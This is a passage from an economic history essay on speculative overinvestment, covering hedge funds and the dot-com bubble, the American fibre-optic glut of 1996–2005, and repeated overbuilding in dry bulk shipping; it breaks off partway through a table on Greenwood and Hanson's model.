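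In early 1999, Soros Fund Management also bet that prices would fall, and its chief investment officer, Stanley Druckenmiller, later admitted that it had done so too early. But between July and September it raised the share of its stock portfolio in expensive technology companies from less than 20% to about 60%. New money flowed into its Quantum Fund while clients were leaving Tiger. Soros still held many of these shares when prices fell, and clients then withdrew money, but the firm survived. Two funds are too few to establish a pattern, but they show what a manager could lose by betting on a fall too early.

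Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier proposed a model in 2003 in which it is rational to do what Soros did. A share price rises above fundamental value, and the gap widens until the bubble bursts. Informed traders discover this one after another, but none knows how many others found out first. No single trader has enough money to bring the price down, so the bubble bursts only when enough of them have sold, or when it becomes too large to continue.

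Each trader therefore has to guess when the others will sell. Suppose that holding the shares for another month earns 6% if the bubble survives and loses 40% if it bursts. Holding is profitable on average as long as the chance of a crash that month is below about 13%. Now suppose there are ten funds, one of them discovers the overpricing each month, and it takes six sellers to cause a crash. A fund that has just found out cannot tell whether it is the first, with five months to go before six funds know, or the tenth, so it waits for a while. The other funds do the same, which makes waiting safer for everyone, and the bubble can continue even after all ten know. It may end with news that is unimportant in itself but that everyone sees at once.

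The assumption that no trader could end the overpricing alone is realistic. Brunnermeier and Nagel note that even the largest hedge funds rarely had more than $20 billion, while Nasdaq shares were worth more than $5 trillion in 1999.

### What hedge funds did

If noise-trader risk or withdrawals were the main obstacle, informed traders should have avoided internet shares or sold too few of them short to correct the price. Only Abreu and Brunnermeier's model predicts that they would own the shares, planning to sell before everyone else.

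Brunnermeier and Nagel studied 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000, using the quarterly reports that large investors must file with American regulators. They defined technology stocks as the fifth of Nasdaq stocks with the highest prices relative to sales. In the third quarter of 1999, the managers increased these stocks from 16% to 29% of their stock portfolios, while the stocks' weight in the whole market rose from 14% to 17%. Technology stock prices then almost doubled by the end of February 2000. In March, the managers still had 31% of their portfolios in these stocks, compared with 21% for the market.

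The filings omit short positions, which might have offset these holdings. Brunnermeier and Nagel therefore checked the funds' returns and found that they rose and fell with technology shares. The funds did sell shares short, but mostly to protect against a fall in the whole market. Even specialist short sellers, who managed only about 0.3% of hedge fund money, did not bet against technology in particular until the second half of 1999.

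The timing of hedge funds' trades suggests that their managers did not simply believe in the boom. Technology shares peaked at different times. Of the 1,019 that peaked in 1999 or 2000, only 285 did so in the first quarter of 2000. On average, hedge funds owned 0.54% of a company one quarter before its shares peaked and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter, and they kept selling after that. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings each quarter would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5% over the next three months, while copying their holdings in other parts of the market would have brought almost no advantage.

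The evidence that hedge funds rode the boom is strong, but whether they knew it was a bubble is less certain. The 4.5% advantage was measured over only twelve quarters and could be partly luck. A manager who was good at choosing technology companies might have sold the weakest ones in time without thinking the whole sector was overpriced. The hedge funds in the sample owned only about 0.3% of all American shares, so their choices are evidence of how sophisticated investors behaved, not of what moved prices.

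Larger institutions seem to have behaved in a similar way. According to *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011), institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did between 1997 and March 2000. When prices began to fall, institutions sold heavily, while individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought faster than before.

### The release of insiders' shares

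A company going public in the late 1990s typically sold only about a fifth of its shares. Founders, employees and early backers held the rest under lock-up agreements, which barred them from selling for a fixed period, usually six months.

Ofek and Richardson think limits on selling help to explain both the boom and its end. When investors disagree about a company and sceptics cannot easily sell its shares short, the most optimistic buyers set the price. If few shares are for sale, a small number of optimists is enough. Once lock-ups expire, insiders who may be less optimistic can sell, and it takes many more optimists to support the same price. Lock-ups on almost $300 billion of internet shares had expired by the summer of 2000.

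In the 21 days around the end of a lock-up, the average internet share did about 9% worse than an index of internet shares. The dates were public long in advance, so in a well-functioning market the expiries should have had little effect on prices. On average, four insiders per company sold shares in the month after expiry, compared with fewer than one in the month before, and insider selling continued for months.

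Ofek and Richardson also report a much larger effect of about a third over six months, but most of it reflects the shares no longer beating the internet index, rather than a drop in price. The shares had beaten the index by 0.23% a day in the months before expiry, and roughly kept pace with it afterwards.

A causal link between lock-ups and the crash itself is harder to show. Schultz compared the losses of internet companies' shares between 13 March and 17 April 2000. Shares in companies whose insiders had been free to sell for some time fell 54%, while those in companies whose lock-ups were just expiring or still in force fell 61%. If new supply had caused the crash, companies whose insiders still could not sell should have lost the least.

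Schultz also tested whether a flood of shares in some internet companies lowered the price of all of them, which could have happened because investors treated the shares as close substitutes. In the estimate most favourable to this idea, lock-up expiries account for about 13 percentage points of a total fall of 58%, and in another for about 7. He attributes most of the rest to the fall in the whole stock market, to which internet shares were very sensitive, though this leaves open why the market fell. He also found no clear link between the monthly returns on internet shares and the number or value of lock-ups that expired that month. Tests like these could miss a loss of confidence that built up over several months as insiders kept selling. Still, lock-ups probably helped to keep individual prices high, and their expiry probably contributed modestly to the crash.

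### Could the prices have been right?

Pastor and Veronesi doubt that internet shares were overpriced. They argue that nobody in the late 1990s knew how fast the new technology companies would grow, and that such uncertainty makes a share more valuable.

Uncertainty about growth raises the share price given by the formula P = D/(r − g). With a payment (D) of 1 next year, a required return (r) of 8% and growth (g) of 5%, a share is worth 33.3. Suppose instead that investors think growth is equally likely to be 3% or 7%. Average growth is still 5%, but the share is worth 20 at 3% growth and 100 at 7%, for an average of 60. The uncertainty almost doubles the price because fast growth adds much more value than slow growth takes away. The fund manager Bill Miller used similar reasoning to defend owning Amazon in 1999, saying that "being wrong isn't very costly, and being right has a high payoff".

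In the same example, prices can boom and crash without anyone making a mistake. A new technology makes growth harder to predict, which raises the price from 33.3 to 60. Investors later learn that growth will be only 3%, and the price falls to 20, a loss of two-thirds. If they had learned that growth would be 7%, the price would have risen to 100 and nobody would call the earlier rise a bubble.

Many technology companies paid no dividends, so Pastor and Veronesi built a fuller model based on the ratio of a company's market value to its book value (its recorded assets minus its debts). In this model, competitors may arrive at any time and end the company's unusually high profits. Pastor and Veronesi calculated that it would take a high level of uncertainty to justify Nasdaq prices on 10 March 2000, but they consider that level plausible because the model also predicts price swings close to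 those that occurred. Several other facts fit their account. Companies' profits varied more widely than usual in the late 1990s, share prices reacted unusually strongly to earnings announcements, and companies went public younger, when investors had less evidence to go on.

In later work they added a second reason for prices to fall, even when a technology succeeds. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, investors can no longer avoid its risks, so they demand a higher return. Campbell and Turner looked for this effect in railway shares but found little evidence of it. Someone who studies only successful technologies will repeatedly find that prices rose and then fell, but investors could not have predicted this because they did not know which technologies would succeed. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies the theory to AI and concludes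 that price-to-earnings ratios will fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer, though the theory cannot predict when the boom will end or whether it will end badly.

This argument explains why prices were both high and volatile, and it is a good reason not to treat the crash as proof that investors were foolish. But it may rely too heavily on uncertainty. In one of Pastor and Veronesi's illustrations, a share sells for 50 times next year's dividend and investors require a 20% return. If investors were certain of the dividend's growth rate, it would have to be 18% a year for ever to justify that price. If the rate could be anything within about seven percentage points of the average, an average of 13.06% is enough. But about 62% of the share's value then comes from the 7% of cases in which the dividend grows by more than 19% a year for ever, which no company can do. Their fuller model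 avoids this absurdity by letting competition end the high profits, but much of the value still depends on rare and extreme success.

The losses were also too widespread for uncertainty about individual companies to explain. If each company's prospects had been a separate gamble, an investor who owned shares in hundreds of them should have had enough big winners to offset the failures. But the index fell by 78%, so investors must have received bad news about the sector as a whole, demanded a much higher return, or changed their minds about prices that had never made sense. The volatility that Pastor and Veronesi cite as evidence for their explanation also fits the last possibility, because shifts in investors' mood make prices swing too.

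Uncertainty about growth cannot explain why Palm was priced so high relative to 3Com. Each 3Com share came with 1.525 Palm shares, so any reason to value Palm more highly was also a reason to value 3Com more highly. If Palm's prospects were uncertain enough to make $95.06 a fair price, those 1.525 shares were worth $144.97, and 3Com was far too cheap at $81.81. Pastor and Veronesi accept that Lamont and Thaler found real irrationality, and claim only that it is not needed to explain the Nasdaq as a whole.

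Palm's mispricing undermines the argument that prices must have been about right because informed traders would otherwise have corrected them. Newspapers reported the error, and it still took two months to correct. Palm does not prove that the Nasdaq as a whole was overpriced, because its publicly traded shares were a tiny part of the market and unusually hard to borrow.

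## American fibre-optic networks, 1996–2005: capacity built for demand that came late

While investors were bidding up internet shares, American telecoms companies were laying cables to carry the expected internet traffic. Those that were publicly traded raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion in 2002 (Doms, 2004, *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*). Internet traffic still roughly doubled in 2001 and grew by another 85% in 2002. But the companies had planned for much faster growth, and so many of them had built on the same routes that prices collapsed.

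Most of the excess capacity was in long-haul networks, which connect cities. Capacity remained scarce in the "last mile", the final stretch of cable to each home or office.

### Why so many companies built at once

Telecoms had long been one of the steadiest American industries. AT&T did over 80% of the country's telecoms business until the government broke it up in 1984, and investors treated its shares like bonds (Noam, 2006, *Fundamental instability*). The break-up left regional companies, the "Baby Bells", in control of local calls. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local markets to new competitors and made the Baby Bells lease parts of their networks to them. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, trace the boom to this change in the rules and to new technology, which together made the industry's future very hard to forecast.

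The number of companies with nationwide fibre networks grew from four in 1990 to ten by 2000. The country's fibre routes lengthened from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000. Chicago was served by about five long-haul companies in 1990 and twenty a decade later. A telecoms consultant told Charles Gerena of the Richmond Fed that in Washington each company "was laying fiber next to what was put there last month". The city's mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging.

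Each company had good reasons to build a large network quickly. A network that reaches 20 cities can connect 190 pairs of cities, while two separate networks of 10 cities each can connect only 90 in total. Running costs are low once the cable is in the ground, so a company with more customers can charge each of them less. Each company also hoped to finish first and win customers before its rivals were ready.

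Noam finds that the companies' forecasts of their own shares of the long-distance market were, taken together, too high. Suppose customers will need 100 units of capacity on a route, and ten companies each build 20 units because they expect to win 20% of the business. Half of the 200 units are surplus, even though every company forecast total demand correctly. If demand is only a quarter of the forecast, customers use 25 of the 200 units, or 12.5%.

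Companies could borrow easily while share prices were rising, because lenders saw more valuable companies as safer borrowers. Some Wall Street analysts also judged a company's progress by how many miles of fibre it had laid. A company could therefore impress investors by laying fibre, then use its higher share price to raise money to lay more.

### The forecast that traffic would double every 100 days

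The forecast of total demand was much less accurate than the companies' forecasts of their market shares. For most of the boom, the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days. In *Growth of the Internet*, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko (2001) found that it was doubling about once a year. Both were then researchers at AT&T, and Odlyzko later wrote about the railway mania.

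A quantity that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of about 12.6 in one year (2^3.65) and nearly 2,000 in three years (2^10.95). A quantity that doubles once a year grows by a factor of only eight over three years. The table applies the faster rate to Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate for the end of 1997.

| December | Estimated US internet backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1997 |
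|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 31,000–50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 394,000–630,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 4.9–7.9 million |

A company that built in 1997 for the traffic it expected three years later would have had a network about 0.4% full.

The claim had once been true. As the World Wide Web spread, traffic grew from 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to about 1,500 at the end of 1996, doubling roughly every 112 days. Growth then fell back to its earlier rate, but people kept quoting the 1995–96 rate. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) gives an industry association's account of how the claim spread. WorldCom, which owned the large internet carrier UUNet, made it in a press release in February 1997. The US Department of Commerce repeated it in April 1998, using data that ended in 1996. UUNet's chief operating officer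 was still repeating it in September 2000.

Simple arithmetic was enough to check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Coffman and Odlyzko calculate that if it had done so from the end of 1994, each of America's 150 million internet users would have been receiving about 5 megabits a second, day and night, by the end of 2000, about 90 times what an ordinary dial-up modem could carry. They had published their own estimate of 100% annual growth in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* in October 1998, before most of the spending on fibre networks took place.

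Carriers kept their traffic figures secret, which made the claim harder to refute, and many people confused traffic with capacity. In a message to network engineers, Andrew Odlyzko described a published exchange in which one industry insider asked about traffic and another answered about capacity, apparently without either noticing. UUNet's capacity, measured by the speed and length of its links, did grow about sevenfold a year from 1997 to 1999. But that showed only how fast UUNet was building, so anyone who treated it as growth in demand was using one company's construction to justify another's.

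Some people thought customers would fill any network that a company built. "Capacity actually creates demand in this business," said Jack Grubman, a leading telecoms analyst. When Britain's academic network doubled the capacity of its transatlantic link in May 1998, it reported in a press release that users had almost filled the link within days, at least on some afternoons. Coffman and Odlyzko looked up the daily records. On the Tuesday before the change, users in Britain received 267 gigabytes from the United States, 58% of what the link could carry. On the Tuesday after, they received 319 gigabytes, which was 19% more traffic but only 34% of the doubled capacity.

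A second error made the first one worse. In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, a set of slides from December 2002, Odlyzko points out that planners applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997 the internet used only about 10% of long-distance capacity. Private data lines used 45%, and demand for those was growing by 40% a year. Telephone calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10%. Growth over the next four years, at those rates, comes to

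0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ = 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0

Odlyzko also puts the actual growth in demand over those four years at about fourfold.

The industry had underestimated demand before the boom. Around 1990, carriers expected it to grow by about 10% a year, and as late as 1995 most engineers thought modest improvements to their equipment would be enough for the foreseeable future. Managers were understandably afraid of repeating the mistake. Odlyzko's *off-topic* (2010) reports an unconfirmed recollection from one large internet provider. Its engineers used to double the marketing department's forecasts, but at the peak of the boom the marketers told them to plan for twice what the engineers thought necessary.

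### More capacity from the same fibre

An optical fibre is a strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. Before 1996, each strand carried a single beam. Wavelength-division multiplexing lets it carry many beams at once, each of a slightly different colour:

1. At one end, a separate laser produces each colour and sends its own stream of data.
2. A multiplexer, which works like a prism in reverse, combines the beams and sends them down one strand.
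3. Amplifiers along the route strengthen all the colours together.
4. At the far end, another device separates the colours, and a receiver reads each one.

A company can therefore add capacity by changing the equipment at the ends of a cable and along it, without digging a new trench. Systems on sale in 1996 carried eight colours of light at 2.5 gigabits a second each, or 20 gigabits a second in all. By 2000 the best systems carried 160 colours, for a total of 400 gigabits a second. A few years later each colour could carry 10 gigabits a second, which raised the total to 1,600.

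Odlyzko estimates that companies increased the amount of long-distance fibre fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while multiplexing increased what each strand could carry about a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore rose about 500-fold, while demand rose fourfold. The hundredfold figure assumes the best equipment on every strand, which nobody had installed. Doms's lower figure, a twentyfold improvement between 1996 and 2000, would still imply a hundredfold rise in potential capacity.

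Odlyzko writes, "Technology successfully met the challenge posed by unrealistic business plans." The industry would have needed both the new fibre and the new equipment if traffic had grown 2,000-fold in three years, but traffic only doubled each year, and better equipment on the old fibre could have handled most of it. Multiplexing also helped a company's rivals as much as the company itself, so a new cable lost much of its scarcity value soon after it was laid.

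By late 2002, all the internet traffic on America's long-distance networks averaged about 300 gigabits a second. A single strand of fibre could carry 800, using 80 colours of light at 10 gigabits a second each. One strand could not have carried all the traffic in practice, because it was going to different cities and carriers need spare capacity for busy periods.

### How much of the fibre was idle?

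Newspapers reported that companies were using only a few per cent of their fibre. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) said that 95% of it was "dark". Another common figure was that carriers used only 3% of their capacity. The two figures measure different kinds of idleness, though people often treated them as the same.

Dark, or unlit, fibre has no equipment attached. Laying spare fibre and leaving it dark can be sensible because most of the cost of a cable is digging the trench. Suppose a trench costs $100,000 a mile, and adding 100 spare strands costs another $10,000. Ignoring interest, the spare strands are worth buying if there is more than a 10% chance that they will save the company from digging again. Some cables contained as many as 432 strands for this reason.

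Lit fibre can also be nearly empty. A company may have equipped only a few of the colours of light that a strand can carry, and those may carry little traffic on average. The 3% figure came from a March 2001 Merrill Lynch study and referred to the average use of active capacity (Hardy 2002, *Is too much fiber not enough?*). The same study estimated that carriers had lit 35% of their fibre.

Industry executives objected that averages were misleading, since carriers have to build for the busiest moments. The consulting firm TeleChoice compared peak demand with lit capacity on 22 major routes and found that 14 were at least 70% full, the level at which carriers usually add capacity. Compound Semiconductor's *Debate rages over fiber glut* notes that Williams Communications, one of the carriers in the study, had paid for part of the research.

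| What the estimate measures | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of fibre that is lit | 35% (Merrill Lynch, 2001); 10% (TeleGeography, about 2003) |
| Share of colours in use on lit fibre | 10% (TeleGeography) |
| Average traffic as a share of active capacity | 3% (Merrill Lynch, 2001), later revised to 6.6% for 2000 and 10.7% for 2002 |
| Peak traffic as a share of lit capacity | 70% or more on 14 of 22 routes (TeleChoice) |

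If companies light a tenth of a network's fibre and use a tenth of the wavelengths on it, they have equipped 1% of its potential capacity. If that 1% is a tenth full on average, traffic takes up 0.1% of the potential. The same network can therefore have a utilisation rate of 10%, 1% or 0.1%, depending on the measure.

Merrill Lynch's revised figures, which allowed for backup capacity, are the most useful because the bank also gave a normal level for comparison: American networks had historically run at an average of 15% of capacity. At 6.6%, carriers in 2000 had a little over twice the active capacity they would normally have had for that much traffic, and at 10.7% they had 1.4 times the normal amount. The surplus was serious but far smaller than "3% used" suggests.

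OFS Fitel, a fibre manufacturer, went further and predicted a shortage by the winter of 2002. It assumed that peak traffic was ten times the average, so average use of 10.7% meant carriers needed 107% of their capacity at the busiest times. Merrill Lynch's analysts thought peaks were only five or six times the average, which would put peak use at 54 to 64%, below the level at which carriers usually add capacity. The president of the Telecommunications Industry Association backed the manufacturer and warned that some people would "pick up the phone and not get dial tone".

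The fall in prices showed that the pessimists about the glut were right. *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002) reports that a high-speed circuit between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and less than $150,000 in early 2002, a fall of over 90%. Prices kept falling through 2003 and 2004, when the expected shortage should have raised them. Dark fibre helps explain why prices fell much further than the surplus of active capacity would suggest. Any of a dozen or more companies on a busy route could light another strand, or add another wavelength of light, for much less than the cost of a new cable, so no company could charge much more than the cost of adding capacity this way.

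### Lending customers the money to buy equipment

The new carriers bought much of their equipment on credit from its manufacturers. This is vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to or invests in its customers so that they can buy its products. Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, and its Canadian rival Nortel were among the largest lenders.

Suppose a manufacturer sells $100 million of equipment, which cost $60 million to make, to a new carrier that has no money:

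1. The manufacturer lends the carrier $100 million, and the carrier uses the loan to buy the equipment.
2. The manufacturer reports $100 million of sales and $40 million of profit. It has received no cash from outside, but it now owns a loan that its accounts value at $100 million.
3. If the carrier finds enough customers, it repays the loan and the profit becomes real.
4. If the carrier goes bankrupt and the manufacturer recovers only $15 million, it must write off $85 million. The $40 million profit has become a $45 million loss.

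A carrier that defaults on its loan from a manufacturer does more damage than the loss of an ordinary customer would, because the manufacturer loses future sales and also has to reverse the profit on past ones. The manufacturer's customers are also likely to fail together, since they all relied on the same traffic forecast and the same willing investors. Until they default, the loans make demand look stronger than it is, which is one of the worries about circular financing among AI companies today.

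By about 2000, Lucent's vendor financing had grown to more than $8 billion, according to Treasury & Risk (2002), equal to about a fifth of its revenue in its best year. Nortel cut its commitments to customers from $4.1 billion at the end of 2000 to $2.8 billion three months later. It had offered $150 million of credit to NETtel, a carrier that filed for bankruptcy in October 2000. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reports that the highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million. If NETtel had drawn the full $150 million and Nortel had received the whole bid, Nortel would have recovered about 14% of the loan.

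In October 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which used radio links to connect office buildings. Winstar missed about $75 million of interest payments in April 2001, filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion, accusing it of breaking their supply agreement (Gregson, 2001, *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing*).

According to Courthouse News, the bankruptcy court found that Lucent had "bullied and threatened" its customer Winstar into acting for Lucent's benefit. When a company goes bankrupt, its trustee can recover certain payments that it made to ordinary creditors in the previous three months. For "insiders", who have influence over the company, the period is twelve months, according to the magazine CFO. In 2000, more than three months before the bankruptcy, Lucent had accepted a $188.2 million loan repayment, one of the few payments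 it received from Winstar. An appeals court agreed in 2009 that Lucent was an insider and had to return the money, according to Daily Herald's *Alcatel-Lucent must pay back $188 mil*.

### The size and speed of the bust

Noam estimates that telecoms shares lost more than $1 trillion in value in America and about $4 trillion worldwide. Lucent's shares rose from $6.38 when the company went public in April 1996 to $71.25 in March 2000, according to Knowledge at Wharton. They then fell 91% in 21 months, to $6.30 in December 2001. JDS Uniphase, which made parts for fibre networks, reported a loss of $56 billion for a single year, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). Most of a loss that large comes from writing down earlier acquisitions that were worth much less than the company paid for them.

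New investment fell almost as abruptly. Telecoms companies' capital spending dropped by 60% in the two years after 2000, which makes this a sharp correction, unlike the railways' 44% fall over two years. Spending by newcomers in local markets fell by nearly 80%, and long-haul companies made the largest cuts. How the companies raised money probably explains much of the difference. Railway shareholders had already promised their instalments, but telecoms companies had to keep finding new lenders and could not find them in 2001. They could also save money by buying less equipment for cables already in place.

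These cuts reduced total American investment in technology. Business spending on computers, software and communications equipment fell by 17% in 2001, after rising by 16% in 2000. Doms estimates that telecoms companies accounted for more than two-thirds of the 2001 drop and for nearly all of the smaller decline in 2002. He relies on older surveys for how these companies divide their spending, but he finds that their role remains outsized under many different assumptions.

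Elsewhere, he finds little sign of overbuilding. The falling price of computers explains most of the growth in technology investment during the 1990s. Productivity also kept growing quickly after the boom, which would be surprising if most companies had wasted their money. Dot-com companies did overspend, but by his rough estimates this explains only a small part of the rise and fall in investment.

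Defaults came in a cluster, with the biggest occurring within about two years of the first. NETtel failed in late 2000 and Winstar in April 2001. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, followed in January 2002. In July 2002, after admitting that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, WorldCom filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

The cables remained after their owners went bankrupt. Wired (2004) describes how companies shed their debts in court and went back to selling capacity in competition with firms that were still paying theirs. Prices on routes between American cities fell by another 55% in the year to mid-2004. In April 2002 the research firm TeleGeography had expected the fall in prices to end soon, because many were already at or below cost. But carriers "keep finding ways of redefining cost", as its director of research put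 it. Those without debts to repay had lower costs, and newer equipment reduced costs further.

The same price falls explain how an industry can go bankrupt while its traffic doubles every year. Noam reports that the price of a circuit fell by 50 to 70% a year between 1998 and 2003. When a carrier's traffic doubles, its revenue stays the same if the price halves and drops by 40% if the price falls by 70%. Internet traffic had also never brought in much money. In 2000, Americans paid less than $25 billion for internet connections and about $300 billion for all telephone services. Mobile phone companies earned $49 billion from calls that amounted to less than a tenth of the internet's traffic.

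Idle capacity lasted longest. Carriers had lit only about 11% of the fibre between major American and European cities by September 2004, more than four years after share prices peaked. By Odlyzko's figures, potential capacity had grown 125 times as much as demand between 1997 and 2001. If the two were roughly in balance in 1997, demand that doubled every year would take about seven years to catch up, and demand that grew by 50% a year would take about twelve. Some of the fibre may never have been needed, because engineers kept finding ways to send more data down each strand. The surplus of active capacity was much smaller, and Merrill Lynch expected use of that capacity to return to the normal 15% around the end of 2003.

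### Who gained, and how mild the recession was

Internet providers paid less for long-distance capacity and passed on part of the saving. Odlyzko calculates that carrying a broadband customer's data across the country cost about $3 a month at 2002 prices. By 2004, many homes could get broadband for only a few dollars more than dial-up. The price of a business connection fell from $1,000 to $2,000 a month in 2000 to $650 to $700, a smaller drop than on long-distance routes because fewer companies competed to provide local links to customers. Google and other large internet companies later acquired idle fibre to connect their data centres.

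The largest telecoms companies also came out of the bust with less competition. Noam measures this with an index that adds up the squares of companies' market shares, so five companies with 20% each score 5 × 20², or 2,000. The American industry's score rose from 1,828 in 1996 to 2,261 in 2005, equivalent to going from about five and a half equal companies to four and a half. The Telecommunications Act was meant to increase competition.

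Workers and suppliers did much worse. American telecoms companies cut about 180,000 jobs. *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*, by Lazonick and March, reports that Lucent had 153,000 employees in 1999 and 29,800 in 2006, when the French company Alcatel took it over. Some of the decline came from divisions that Lucent sold or spun off, but its revenue also shrank by more than three-quarters.

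The wider economy suffered surprisingly little. The 2001 recession lasted eight months, from March to November, and the economy still grew by about 1% that year. Technology investment had been adding about three-quarters of a percentage point to annual growth, but in 2001 it subtracted 0.4 points. This swing of more than a point slowed growth but was too small to cause a deep slump by itself. Telecoms companies' capital spending peaked at only about 1.2% of GDP, whereas British railway investment had reached 7.3% of GDP in 1847. The Federal Reserve also cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, which supported spending on houses and cars. Jobs recovered more slowly than output, and unemployment kept rising until June 2003, when it reached 6.3%.

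## Bulk shipping: repeated overbuilding without a new technology

Owners of dry bulk ships, which carry loose cargo such as iron ore, coal and grain, have repeatedly ordered too many of them. Their task is easier than that of railway and telecoms companies, which had to guess how people would use something new. Dry bulk ships have changed only gradually, and records of what a ship cost and earned go back to 1976.

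No shipowner can keep rivals out by building first, as the railways tried to do. *Sinking Ships* (Doshchyn, 2023) reports that the largest firm owns only about 3% of the fleet and that many owners have a single ship. Customers send almost as much cargo when freight rates rise, because they seldom have another cheap way to move ore across an ocean. The supply of ships is also almost fixed in the short run. An order usually takes 18 months or more to fill, according to *Disentangling demand and supply shocks in the shipping freight market*, and can take up to four years. The ship then stays in service for about 25 years. A small change in the amount of cargo can therefore cause a very large change in the freight rate.

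Jacks and Stuermer, in *Dry Bulk Shipping and the Evolution of Maritime Transport Costs, 1850-2020*, found that changes in demand were by far the most important cause of booms and busts in freight rates over those 170 years, and that unexpected changes in the supply of ships mattered much less. Shipowners may still have contributed to the busts by overbuilding, because ships ordered in response to high demand count as a delayed effect of that demand rather than as an unexpected change in supply.

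### Thirty new ships for a shortage of ten

Suppose that 100 identical ships carry all the cargo in a market, and demand grows until there is enough cargo to fill 110. A new ship costs $30 million and loses $1.2 million of its value each year. The crew costs $6,000 a day, and the ship is available for hire 357 days a year. An owner who requires an 8% return needs a freight rate of about $16,200 a day. The shortage pushes the rate up to $40,000. At that rate a ship earns $10.9 million a year after crew costs and loss of value, more than a third of the price of a new one.

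Ten owners see this, and each orders three ships, which arrive two years later.

| Period | Ships | Ships needed | Freight rate per day | Yearly earnings per ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 100 | 100 | $16,200 | $2.4 million |
| Two years of shortage | 100 | 110 | $40,000 | $10.9 million |
| New ships arrive | 130 | 110 | $6,000 | −$1.2 million |
| Five years after that | 110 | 110 | $16,200 | $2.4 million |

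With twenty ships too many, owners undercut one another until the rate barely covers the crew's wages. If they order nothing more and scrap four old ships a year, the surplus lasts five years. Someone who owned a ship from the start earns about $15.5 million over the seven years, not much less than the $16.8 million he would have earned at the normal rate. The thirty new ships arrive at the start of the five bad years.

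An order for three ships would have been reasonable if the other nine owners had ordered seven between them, but they ordered 27. Economists call this failure to allow for rivals' orders competition neglect. The other mistake in Greenwood and Hanson's model is over-extrapolation, or treating a temporary shortage as a lasting one. If port congestion caused the shortage by tying up ten ships, and it clears before the new ships arrive, the market needs only 100 ships again. Every new ship would then be surplus, whether the owners had ordered ten or thirty.

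Competition neglect also occurs in online auctions. *eBay's Crowded Evenings* found that a disproportionate number of sellers timed their auctions to end during peak bidding hours. The crowding made those auctions less likely to find a buyer and lowered their prices. The pattern was stronger among sellers who had probably chosen their ending time deliberately, which suggests that they had considered when buyers would be bidding but not how many other sellers would choose the same hours.

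### What happens to people who buy ships in good times

Greenwood and Hanson tested these ideas on monthly data from 1976 to 2010. They needed to know what an investor would have made by buying a ship at any given time, hiring it out and later selling it. For the typical ship they used a five-year-old Panamax, a mid-sized bulk carrier. The return over one year is

return = (price next year + net earnings during the year) / price today − 1

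Both prices are for a five-year-old ship, so net earnings are calculated after deducting a year's depreciation as well as crew costs. If an investor pays $40 million, has net earnings of $5 million, and five-year-old ships sell for $30 million a year later, his return is −12.5%. The excess return is this return minus the interest he could have earned on US Treasury bills.

When ships earned a lot, second-hand prices were high, owners ordered many new ships, and returns over the next one to three years tended to be low. Doshchyn repeated the tests with ten more years of data, a stricter statistical method and a correction for changes in the ship size used in the records. His estimates for the following two years are below. A "typical rise" is one standard deviation, and dollar amounts are in 2011 prices.

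| Signal | Typical rise | Change in two-year excess return |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings per ship | $4.25 million | −8 percentage points |
| Price of a five-year-old ship | $16.7 million | −15 percentage points |
| Orders over the past year, minus scrapping | 9.8% of the fleet | −7.5 percentage points |

Greenwood and Hanson's estimates for earnings were more than twice as large, so the same $4.25 million rise would imply a return at least 16 points lower. Their estimates were also statistically stronger. In Doshchyn's version, only the result for orders is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

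High earnings do not last long in this industry. In Doshchyn's data, the correlation between earnings today and earnings a year later is 0.44, and after two years it falls to 0.17. If ships are earning $4.25 million more than average, they should earn about $1.9 million more than average a year later and $0.7 million more the year after that. Discounted at 8%, all these extra earnings add up to about $7 million, but a typical swing in ship prices is $16.7 million. This is only a rough check, because changes in the cost of building ships account for some of the difference. But Greenwood and Hanson also conclude that ship prices are far too volatile given how quickly earnings return to normal.

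Buyers did not expect booms to last for ever. The average price in Doshchyn's data is about nine times average yearly earnings, whereas the highest price is only about four times the highest earnings. Moutzouris and Nomikos (2019), in *Earnings Yield and Predictability in the Dry Bulk Shipping Industry*, found that when earnings are high relative to ship prices, earnings tend to fall afterwards. If Greenwood and Hanson are right, buyers knew rates would fall but expected the fall to take longer than it did.

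### How much neglect it takes

Greenwood and Hanson's *Internet Appendix* (2013) sets out their model in full. In its simplest version, demand rises once and stays high, and new ships arrive after a year. Each year the industry orders a fraction s of the ships it is short of, where s solves

θs² + (r + θb)s − b = 0

Here r is the return that owners require, and θ is the share of their rivals' response that they take into account, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they foresee all of it. The term b is the amount by which one more ship in service lowers everyone's yearly earnings, divided by the amount by which one more order raises the price of a ship.

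Take r = 8% and b = 0.5, which are illustrative values, and a shortage of ten ships.

| Share of rivals' response that owners foresee | Ships ordered in the first year | Position when they arrive |
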